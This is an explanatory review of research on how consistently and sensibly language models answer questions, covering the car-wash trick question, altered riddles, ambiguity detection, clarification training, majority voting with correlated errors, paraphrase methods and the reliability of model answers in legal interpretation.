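In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. Their answers compared two ways of covering 50 metres but left out the purpose of the trip, which requires the car.

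Wunderlich (2026) ran the *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* for Opper, a company that sells access to models. The test asked each model ten times whether to walk or drive 50 metres to get a car washed. Five models always gave the right answer, which is to drive, 33 never did, and 15 gave both answers. GPT-5 was right seven times, Kimi K2.5 five times and Gemini 2.5 Pro four times. In one run Gemini wrote that the car needs to be at the car wash, and in another that walking 50 metres takes less than a minute. Some people also got the question wrong, since only 71.5% of 10,000 people given the same choice said drive.

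A model can also say "drive" for a bad reason. Perplexity's Sonar Pro did so because it calculated that walking burns calories and that producing the food causes more pollution than the drive. Or a model may simply favour the cautious option. To detect this, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the unstated condition. Someone who needs to move a couch has to drive, for example, but someone with a lamp can carry it. They ran each version seven times on ten models, in the versions available in July 2026:

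| | Missed the condition when it applied | Acted on it when it didn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20% | 39% |
| Human raters | 4% | 10% |

Claude would have scored perfectly on a test with only the couch version. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the raters' own judgements decided which pairs stayed in the test. Models still had trouble when an object had to be at the destination, as at the car wash. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

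Li and colleagues also varied the distance for seven open models and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. Let s(d) be the logarithm of the probability of "walk" minus that of "drive" at distance d. They found that, roughly,

s(d) for the car wash = s(d) for the coffee shop + a constant

where the constant is negative. If the need for the car settled the matter, distance would make no difference. Instead, it only subtracts a fixed amount from the model's preference for walking. GPT-OSS-120B scored just +0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so a shift of about −2.5 was enough to make it drive. The other six preferred walking more strongly and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

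The text around a question can also affect the answer. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 20 runs when the prompt added only a set of reasoning instructions. When two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products included the same instructions, it answered "drive" in six of 20 runs with one prompt and in none with the other. With the prompt that produced six correct answers, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be there, but only two of those seven recommended driving.

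A model can notice a problem with a request and still go along with it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests included numbers that prompt a calculation. GPT-5.5 pointed out the problem and declined in 45.5% of cases, but in another 21.7% it noticed the problem and went along anyway. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 27.1% and 44.0%. These rates don't apply to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had failed. The models often knew the missing condition, since they could state it when asked about it outside the original task.

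### Riddles with the trick removed

With famous riddles, models make the opposite mistake and look for a hidden meaning where there is none. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so that ordinary counting is enough. They made 30 such pairs and ran every question ten times on each of nine models. They also gave six questions each to 100 people:

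| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles. Memorisation seems to be a large part of the cause. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue, and some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models that had memorised a riddle better were more likely to solve it, but less likely to solve its altered version. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same behaviour in models from 2024 and early 2025.

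The wording of the riddles partly excuses the models. Many of the altered versions still end with "How is that possible?", which suggests a catch, and nobody normally asks how a cowboy can stay from Friday to Monday. But people who saw the same wording mostly gave the plain answer, and the scoring accepted inventive answers that solved the problem. A stronger reservation about the results is that none of the models used extended reasoning. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 91% right across both versions and had the smallest drop.

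Claude Opus 4.6 answered "drive" in all ten of Wunderlich's runs but had one of the two largest drops on the altered riddles. A good result on one kind of trick question therefore doesn't show that a model interprets questions sensibly in general.

### What should a model do?

A model can answer such a question literally. The user then doesn't depend on the model's guess about their motives, which suits people who choose their words carefully, such as programmers. But most people leave out what they think is obvious. For them, it is better to answer what they probably meant, as a person would, although a wrong guess can go unnoticed.

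A model can also state its assumption, for example "No, if you mean last December". This adds a few words and lets the user correct the assumption if it is wrong. But the user has to be able to tell that it is an assumption. GPT-4.1's sentences about Alabama began "In June, during the era of segregation", which names the period but makes it sound as if June had been special.

The remaining option is for the model to ask which reading is meant. This is safest when the readings lead to different answers and a mistake would be serious. It is a nuisance when little is at stake, and impossible when a program accepts only a single word. One commenter on the forum post thought a reply such as "Year?" was exactly right in that situation, and the author agreed. The post cites OpenAI's argument that training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, which would discourage models from asking.

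In ordinary conversation, the best default seems to be for the model to state its assumption, and to ask a question when the stakes are high. But users can adapt to any of these policies if the model applies it consistently. If they know that a chatbot always takes "December" to mean the last one, they will add "1941" when they need to. If it reads 7 December one way and 12 December another, users can't tell when to add the year. A consistent policy can still lead to different actions in different cases. For example, people can learn that a model asks only if the readings give different answers.

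### Finding the ambiguous words

To follow such a rule, a model has to detect that a question is ambiguous. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) proposes ShaQ, a method that detects ambiguity and finds which words are responsible. One language model marks the ambiguous phrases, and another writes possible meanings for each. A third answers the question under every combination of meanings, and a fourth groups answers that say the same thing. ShaQ then calculates how much the entropy of the answers falls when each phrase is clarified.

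In their example, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the question is whether he went to make a deposit. He may be a customer or a robber, and the bank may be a building or a riverside. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely and the answer is yes only for a customer in a building. The entropy is then 0.811 bits. Clearing up "the man" removes 0.311 bits if "the bank" is still unclear, but 0.500 bits if it is already clear. ShaQ takes the average over both orders, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value:

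(0.311 + 0.500)/2 = 0.406 bits

"The bank" gets the same amount, and together they account for all of the uncertainty.

ShaQ should give an ambiguous question a higher score than an unambiguous one, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, ShaQ did this 65.8% of the time with GPT-4, compared with 60.9% for the best alternative. But when GPT-5.4-mini produced and grouped the answers, an older method did slightly better (64.6% against 63.6%). On AmbiEnt, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, ShaQ scored 77.7%, and no other type of method reached 60%.

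A language model playing the user changed 5.5 words on average when it reworded unclear questions with ShaQ's help, compared with 6.5 to 7.5 with other methods. The entropy fell by only 0.04, so the rewording resolved little. In simulated medical interviews, ShaQ marked the words "pretty dark" in a patient's description of phlegm, and the doctor next asked whether there was blood in it. This example is promising, but it doesn't show how often the method finds what a doctor would ask about. ShaQ also depends on a model to list the possible meanings, and Gemini's list for the mammoth question left out the obvious meaning.

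### Training a model when to ask

Even when a model knows that a question is ambiguous, it still has to decide whether to guess, answer each reading or ask. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a small Google model, Gemma 2 9B, to make this choice according to costs stated in the prompt. It earned the reward

accuracy − α × (questions asked) − β × (words in the final answer)

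with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose that asking or covering both readings would each raise expected accuracy by 15 points, and that covering both takes ten extra words:

| Cost of a question (α) | Cost of a word (β) | Net gain from asking | Net gain from covering both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 13 | −35 | Ask |
| 20 | 0.7 | −5 | 8 | Cover both |
| 20 | 5 | −5 | −35 | Guess |

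A high α might suit someone who dislikes long exchanges, and a high β someone listening while driving.

A second copy of Gemma played the user and knew which meaning was intended. For example, a question about Louisville's basketball championships could refer to the men's or the women's team. The researchers generated many conversations at different costs, trained the assistant on the ones with the highest reward, and repeated this three times. These are the average rewards on ambiguous questions:

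| | AmbigQA | PACIFIC (questions about financial documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with the costs in the prompt | −34.5 | 11.5 |
| Untrained, always guesses | 1.3 | 42.4 |
| Untrained, always asks | −9.6 | 45.5 |
| Trained | 6.6 | 54.3 |

The untrained model did worse when it chose how to respond than when it always guessed. Stronger models weren't reliable at this either. On AmbigQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked clarifying questions more often as the penalty for asking rose, going from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted in the right direction, but it covered several readings so often that its reward on ambiguous questions was still negative.

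Training worked much better on average than on individual requests. Berant and colleagues looked at cases where changing the penalty for asking a question from 0 to 20, or from 20 to 0, changed whether asking was the best choice. The trained model made the right switch in 45% of these cases on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC. When the penalty for words changed whether it should cover several readings, it made the right switch in only 9% and 14% of cases. A user who set these penalties would get roughly the right number of questions over time but couldn't predict whether the model would ask about a particular request.

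## What makes answers more consistent, and does that make them right?

Some remedies address a single cause of inconsistency. Batch-invariant computation makes a server return the same text for the same prompt, translating premises into symbols keeps beliefs about the topic from affecting whether an argument is judged valid, and training can teach a model to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. More general remedies combine several answers, change the prompt or retrain the model. Many of these raise average accuracy, but they help least when a model consistently favors a wrong answer.

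### Taking a majority vote

The simplest way to reduce random variation in answers is to ask the same question in several fresh conversations and keep the most common answer. Researchers call this "self-consistency", although it is a way to choose an answer rather than a measure of how consistent a model is.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, a model has a chance p of being right in each run, and the runs are independent. A vote over five runs is right if at least three of them are:

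10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.7, this is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.84. For p = 0.4, it is 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.32. Voting favours whichever answer the model gives most often, so it also makes a wrong answer more consistent. At p = 0.4, two people who each ask once get the same answer 52% of the time. If each takes a majority vote over 25 runs, they agree 74% of the time, but each vote is right only 15% of the time.

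When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote can be right even if p is below a half, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are all different. Arithmetic suits voting because there are many ways to get a sum wrong. On the GSM8K word problems, a vote over 40 runs raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an early Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

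### Why runs of one model are not independent

Each run samples its own tokens at random, but all the runs use the same weights. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) points out that the runs therefore share any systematic mistake, and averaging can't remove it. When one run gets a question wrong, another probably will too, because the question is likely to be hard for the model.

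The table shows how much this matters. The last column is for an invented model with a 0.8 chance of being right on three quarters of the questions and a 0.4 chance on the rest, so its average is also 70%:

| Runs in the vote | 0.7 on every question | 0.4 on every question | Mixed, average 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 79% |
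| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 75% |

As the vote grows, the mixed model's accuracy rises and then falls, because a large enough vote gets every question in the harder quarter wrong. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports a similar pattern in newer models, where gains levelled off early and sometimes reversed as the number of runs grew. The paper suggests that extra runs add noise to problems the models already solve, but a mixture of easy and hard questions could also explain the pattern.

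*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a set of correlated votes is worth. If γ is the correlation between errors, n votes are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

At a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten.

Measurements show that repeated runs often share errors. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that the runs settled on a wrong answer in 42% to 60% of cases on the hard science questions of GPQA. In three of the four comparisons, this should almost never have happened if every question had been equally hard. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models stood in for individual voters, and Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of them. Using five runs instead of one did not change the error rate of the worst-represented group by a statistically detectable amount.

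In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran two small models 64 times on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting over all 64 answers gave a lower chance of being right than a single run on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 percentage points.

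Those percentages make voting seem more harmful than it is. If a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, voting lowers that chance to about zero, which counts as harm but makes very little difference to the user. On an easier test, voting would reduce accuracy on fewer questions.

Taking a vote among different models doesn't always correct mistakes, because models can share them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weaker models can also outvote the best one even without shared mistakes, so a second opinion from an equally good model may still be useful.

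### Declining to answer when runs disagree

Disagreement between runs can also serve as a warning. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each question ten times and counted an answer as consistent if it appeared in at least nine runs. They used MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the MMLU knowledge test, and the 1,273 test questions of MedQA, which come from the US medical licensing exam. Most of the small models, which had 2 to 8 billion weights, answered 50% to 85% of questions consistently.

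A system could answer only those questions and decline the rest. These are some of the results:

| Model and temperature | Questions answered consistently | Right when consistent | Consistent but wrong, out of all questions | Average accuracy of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MMLU-Redux* | | | | |
| Llama-3 8B, 0.3 | 53% | 81% | 10% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct, 0.3 | 79% | 73% | 22% | 64.5% |
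| Llama-3 8B Instruct, 1.0 | 50% | 86% | 7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, 0.3 | 96% | 84% | 15% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, 1.0 | 87% | 88% | 10% | 82.3% |
| *MedQA* | | | | |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3 8B, 0.3 | 88% | 74% | 23% | 71.7% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3 8B, 0.7 | 60% | 79% | 13% | 70.1% |
| BioMistral 7B, 0.3 | 75% | 34% | 49% | 37.1% |

The method works best here for Llama-3 8B Instruct at a temperature of 1.0. A single run is wrong on about 38% of questions, while the filtered system gives a wrong answer on only 7%. But it leaves half the questions unanswered, including 21% on which the most common answer was right.

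A higher temperature made the filter stricter on MMLU-Redux, because more randomness exposes answers that the model only slightly prefers. Disagreement is little use as a warning at a temperature of zero, because nearly all runs then agree, whether they are right or wrong.

Filtering for consistent answers is of little use if the model doesn't know the subject. Two thirds of BioMistral's consistent MedQA answers were wrong, and its accuracy on them was slightly lower than on the whole test. Agreement between runs was also a poor guide to correctness in Bahuguna's experiment. On the questions where the runs agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

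The nine-in-ten rule is also loose. Pinhanez and colleagues chose it to represent a 99% success rate, but a model that gives its preferred answer in only 90% of runs would still pass 74% of the time (0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1).

Even a perfect measure of disagreement can't catch a mistake that a model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that models repeated in all 15 extra runs, and tested whether various methods could distinguish them from right answers. A method based on disagreement scored 0.36 to 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On wrong answers that varied between runs, it scored 0.82 to 0.92. The low scores are expected almost by definition, because the repeated errors never vary, while right answers sometimes do.

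Tan and colleagues found that using a different model helped more. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same mistake every time, Llama-3.1 70B consistently made that mistake on only 9.6%. The result for Colombian law was much worse, but it came from a different kind of test. Models can all choose the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question, whereas Tan and colleagues used free-text answers and counted a mistake as shared only if the second model repeated it in every run.

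They also trained a program to detect errors from a model's activations. In every combination they tested, the program was better at detecting repeated errors when it also used the activations of a second model processing the first model's answer. For Llama-3.1 8B on science questions, its score rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Using the second model requires access to its weights and a set of answers that someone has already marked.

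### Rewording the question before answering

Repeating a question in the same words can't show whether the answer depends on the wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by having the model write several paraphrases of a question and then give one answer with all the wordings in its context. They hoped that some wording would help the model recall a fact it had learned but couldn't reliably retrieve.

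They tested seven models on part of SimpleQA. Correct answers rose in six of them, which the researchers present as an improvement. But in five of those six, wrong answers rose far more, because the models declined to answer less often. These are the results for four of the seven, with the score in the last column being right answers minus wrong ones:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
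|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | −30.3 → −55.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | −45.6 → −72.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | −10.6 → −8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | −4.6 → −0.5 |

With a prompt that told it to say when it didn't know, GPT-3.5 gave about nine additional wrong answers for each additional right one. GPT-4o was the only model that gave fewer right answers, but it arguably benefited because its wrong answers fell by even more. Only GPT-4.1 fits the hoped-for explanation reasonably well, and it gained 2.4 points.

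The researchers measured only how many answers were right, wrong or missing, so the experiment doesn't show whether two people who word a question differently would get the same answer more often.

### Using paraphrases to check a step of the reasoning

Long reasoning can go wrong at a single word. In one problem, 7,000 of 10,000 spectators are men, and the rest include five times as many children as women. A model that starts by finding the number of "women" may subtract 7,000 from 10,000 and conclude there are 3,000 women. If it starts with the "remaining" spectators instead, it can then correctly divide the 3,000 into 500 women and 2,500 children.

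*Finding the Cracks* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases to find such words. The model first solves the original problem and writes several paraphrases. The program puts each paraphrase in front of the finished solution and checks, token by token, whether the model would still have written the same thing. It finds the place where the model most strongly prefers a different token, cuts the solution off there, and tries ten tokens in that position. The model completes each version once for the original question and once for each paraphrase. The program chooses the version whose answer to the original agrees with the most answers to the paraphrases.

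These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1 8B:

| Method | GSM8K word problems | MATH-500 | ARC science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 77.4% | 31.0% | 58.9% |
| Vote over 48 runs of the original wording | 80.6% | 37.8% | 60.8% |
| Vote over 40 runs across paraphrases | 83.6% | 40.6% | 61.6% |
| Full method | 88.2% | 50.0% | 88.3% |
| Full method, but with an ordinary vote at the end | 87.2% | 48.2% | 86.2% |

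Voting across paraphrases worked slightly better than voting over repeats, even with fewer runs. This makes sense if an unlucky wording can lead every repeat to the same mistake. But agreement between paraphrases contributed only one or two points to the full method. Most of the gain came from finding a good place to try a different token. When the program chose that place at random, accuracy was 82.1% on GSM8K and 42.1% on MATH-500.

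Gains varied by model. Mistral 7B scored 14.6% on MATH-500, barely above the 14.2% from ordinary voting. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a larger model that reasons at length, improved from 56.7% to 70.0% on a set of competition problems. The large gain on ARC may partly reflect a low starting score, since another study measured 78% for the same Llama model on a mixture of ARC and two similar tests.

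The method needs no training, so it could in principle work on any question with a short final answer, but Shi and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and ARC, not on questions about documents. On the simpler mathematics sets, it took about six to eight times as long as generating a single solution. It also requires token probabilities and the ability to restart a half-finished solution, which chat app users don't have.

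Faulty paraphrases are another risk. In one problem from the paper, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, so the answer is three bolts. A sample paraphrase changes the amount of white to "one and a half times that amount", which makes the answer five.

### Training on paraphrases

Training a model to ignore differences in wording could remove the need for repeated runs. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) collected multiple-choice questions and had two models paraphrase them. He kept the questions that a third model, Llama-3.1 8B, answered correctly in every ordering of the options for some wordings but not for others. He then trained three small models to restate a question in their own words, write a paraphrase, check that the same option was still correct, and answer.

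To measure consistency, he calculated each question's accuracy under three wordings, took the standard deviation of the three figures, and averaged it over all questions. His published score is −log₂ of this average. Converted back into percentage points, where a smaller spread means more consistent answers, the results are:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Spread between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
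| Llama-3.1 8B | General knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | General knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | General knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Answers became both more consistent and more accurate in four of the six cases. Mistral's mathematics answers became more accurate but less consistent. Llama's became more consistent but less accurate, as BERT's did when Elazar and colleagues trained it only to give matching answers.

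Llama's improvement in consistency is probably overstated. The test contained only questions on which the untrained Llama had already been inconsistent, so almost any change would have made it look more consistent on them. The trained models were also prompted to paraphrase first, while the untrained ones got an ordinary prompt. Without a test of the new prompt on the untrained models, we can't tell how much the training added.

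It is also unclear whether the benefit carries over to new kinds of question. The training and test questions were different, but they came from the same four collections, and the same two models had paraphrased them. Choi left out any question that came with a passage, so the study did not test how a trained model would answer questions about a text such as a lease.

### Telling the model which source to use

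None of these methods specifies whether a model should rely on the supplied text or on background knowledge. The obvious remedy is to specify this in the prompt. As described earlier, doing so worked almost every time for five recent models given a single false sentence, but less reliably for GPT-5.2 given an implausible passage.

*Humains-Junior* (Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron, 2025) tested a longer instruction. The prompt tells the model to recall what it already knows about the subject, look for gaps and conflicts between that knowledge and the document, and then give the document priority even where it contradicts established facts. The test was FACTS Grounding, which requires long answers based only on documents of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as medicine, law and finance. Three models judged the answers.

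On 100 questions, the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 88.3% to 93.3%. The paper reports that GPT-4o gained 11.8 points, reaching 85.3%, but this seems to compare its score on 100 questions with a baseline of 73.5% on 500. The paper also gives a GPT-4o baseline of 78% on the first 100 questions, which would make the gain 7.3 points, although the judges may have differed. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on a score of 85% is about seven points either way, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

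Small models showed no statistically significant benefit from the prompt alone. A model with 3.8 billion weights gained 17.7 points when the researchers also trained it on conversations that followed the same procedure. Training without the prompt added little. The researchers work for the company that makes the model, so an independent test would be valuable.

The prompt combines an instruction about sources with reasoning steps and worked examples, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. FACTS Grounding mainly tests whether a model adds claims that the document doesn't support, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the model will apply an unusual definition of "night" when the evening is still bright.

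### What larger models and longer reasoning have changed

Larger models vary much less when someone repeats a question. In the study by Pinhanez and colleagues, three models with roughly 50 to 80 billion weights answered 96% to 99% of MMLU-Redux questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3. But they answered 15% to 29% of all questions consistently and wrongly. The researchers caution that larger models may also have seen more of the test in training.

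Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families. On science questions, errors that varied between runs became much rarer as models grew, while errors that a model repeated every time stayed about as common or increased slightly. Comparing runs therefore catches a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes.

Written reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. He ran two model sizes on five tests, eight times per question, and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. With reasoning on, wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, for example, the rate for the 8-billion-weight model rose from 38% to 51%.

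Reasoning models get fewer questions wrong, and the questions they still miss might have more tempting wrong answers. To check this, Althoubi looked only at questions that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. Wrong answers still matched each other more often with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

Despite this, voting didn't become less effective overall. The share of questions on which fewer than half the runs were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, so matching errors could win the vote on fewer questions. On MATH-500, voting over eight runs removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning. Giving more weight to runs that seemed more confident was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test.

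Strong agreement can still be misleading in a more capable model. Althoubi cites Ding (2026), who found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its runs agreed. The exact figure is uncertain because students on a graduate course submitted the runs without recording the model version. When Ding shuffled the answer options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. Some of the agreement apparently came from an option's position rather than its content, which repeating an identical prompt can't reveal.

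## When can a professional rely on a model's answer?

A professional can rely on a model's answer when checking it is easy or when a mistake would do little harm. Otherwise, they need to know how often the answer would change if they asked again, and how often a stable answer is wrong. Researchers have studied both questions in law, where a large part of the job is choosing between the text and background knowledge. For example, a lawyer follows a lease's definition of "winter" but has to look elsewhere if the lease doesn't define the word.

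### The same appeal, twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, started with 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. It also changed the names, because the models had almost certainly seen the original decisions in training. Three models then had to say which party should win, 20 times per case, with the same prompt and a temperature of zero:

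| Model | Cases in which the winner changed at least once | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A case counted as changed if even one of its 20 runs gave a different answer. Even if every changed case for GPT-4o had split ten to ten, two lawyers who each asked it once would have got different winners in only about 23% of cases. The true figure is probably much lower, because nearly all the runs agreed in many of the changed cases.

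Claude was by far the most consistent model, but it agreed with the court only slightly more than half the time. High accuracy was unlikely because the cases had divided the judges. The summaries may also have left out something that mattered to the court, since the models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time.

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight they gave each argument, so a lawyer who read just one would have found nothing wrong with it. In one case, a limit on commercial speech was lawful only if it went no further than necessary, and the models answered that it passed this test in some runs and failed it in others.

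The judges disagreed about these cases too, so the models' inconsistent answers aren't surprising. But people expect a judge's decision to rest on reasons. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who lost his post after settling a custody case with a coin toss. Eric Posner, a law professor, would also leave close calls to people. He says in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* that he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

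All of these models date from 2024. The researchers also tested o1, which reasons at length, on 50 of the cases, and it changed its answer on 14. However, its temperature was fixed at 1, so some variation was inevitable.

### Ordinary words in insurance policies

American judges often interpret legal texts by the ordinary meaning of their words, and some have asked chatbots what that meaning is. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about "landscaping" and "physically restrained". Another judge used ChatGPT to test whether it is common knowledge that leaving a dog in a hot car for over an hour is harmful. In these cases the court wants the model's background knowledge. Newsom noticed that models sometimes gave subtly different answers to the same question. This "initially spooked" him, though Techdirt quotes him as later finding it unremarkable.

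In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested models on 138 invented insurance claims. Each prompt gave a definition from the policy, described a loss and asked whether the policy covered it. The researchers worded the question in nine ways, such as "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?", the same question with "no or yes", and whether the model disagreed that John was not covered. They recorded which answer the model favoured in its first token, so the models could not reason in writing before answering.

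Fifteen models each gave nine answers on each of 138 claims. Only nine of the resulting 2,070 sets of answers had the same verdict throughout. The inconsistency is less serious than this suggests, because some of the questions contained double negatives that also confuse people, and most of the models were small. Three models gave the same verdict on every claim when asked the plainest form of the question. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, was fully consistent on only five claims, but at least seven of its nine answers agreed on 125 of the 138.

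The claims came from an earlier study in which more than 1,300 people judged them. GPT-4's answers to the plainest question predicted the majority's verdict 83% of the time, while always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. The 83% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used those people's answers to set how strongly GPT-4 had to favour "covered" for its answer to count as a yes.

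One insurance policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". A sculptor had filled her bathtub with paint, and the tub cracked. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer that she was. The question drew attention to the words "internal source", which fit a bathtub, and GPT-4's answer may not have taken into account the word "water" in the definition.

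Purushothama and colleagues also describe a 2026 follow-up in which Petersen and colleagues tested GPT-5. With reasoning switched on, the model was relatively robust to changes in the question, but its answers still didn't match people's well. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) call sensitivity to such changes the "reliability gap" and the mismatch with people's answers the "epistemic gap". The reliability gap seems to have narrowed much more than the epistemic gap in GPT-5.

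Whether 83% is good enough depends partly on how well judges do. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez (2025) found that leading models predicted how people read a legal text about as well as judges who relied on dictionaries and rules of interpretation. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should be wary of a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of which answers are wrong.

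Kruse (2026) is more optimistic. He had GPT-4o play the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey about the word "vehicle", and found no statistically significant difference between its answers and theirs. He proposes a chatbot with a locked prompt, which would stop a party from rewording a question until it gets the answer it wants. But someone still has to choose the locked wording, and good results on one well-known example don't show that the method works for "landscaping".

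Clients rarely phrase questions as lawyers do. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal test questions in everyday language, and then as someone in distress might ask them. One of three leading models was almost unaffected, while another got significantly worse. Distressed wording occasionally helped, because it emphasised a fact that mattered. A firm that tests a tool only with its lawyers' questions may not learn how the tool will answer the public.

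### Contracts that depart from the usual

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked lay readers, lawyers and models to predict it. Lay readers were right about half the time, lawyers 59% of the time and models 88%. The models' accuracy fell when the researchers removed the rest of the contract, and their predictions changed to match when a contract was rewritten to suggest the opposite answer. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and a third from the wording of the contract.

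The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% accurate when the parties had agreed on something unusual. Although that was still better than any group of people tested, unusual terms are often the reason a client needs a lawyer to read the contract. Asking a second model probably wouldn't have caught many of these mistakes, since Arbel and Hoffman report that differently trained models kept giving the same answer.

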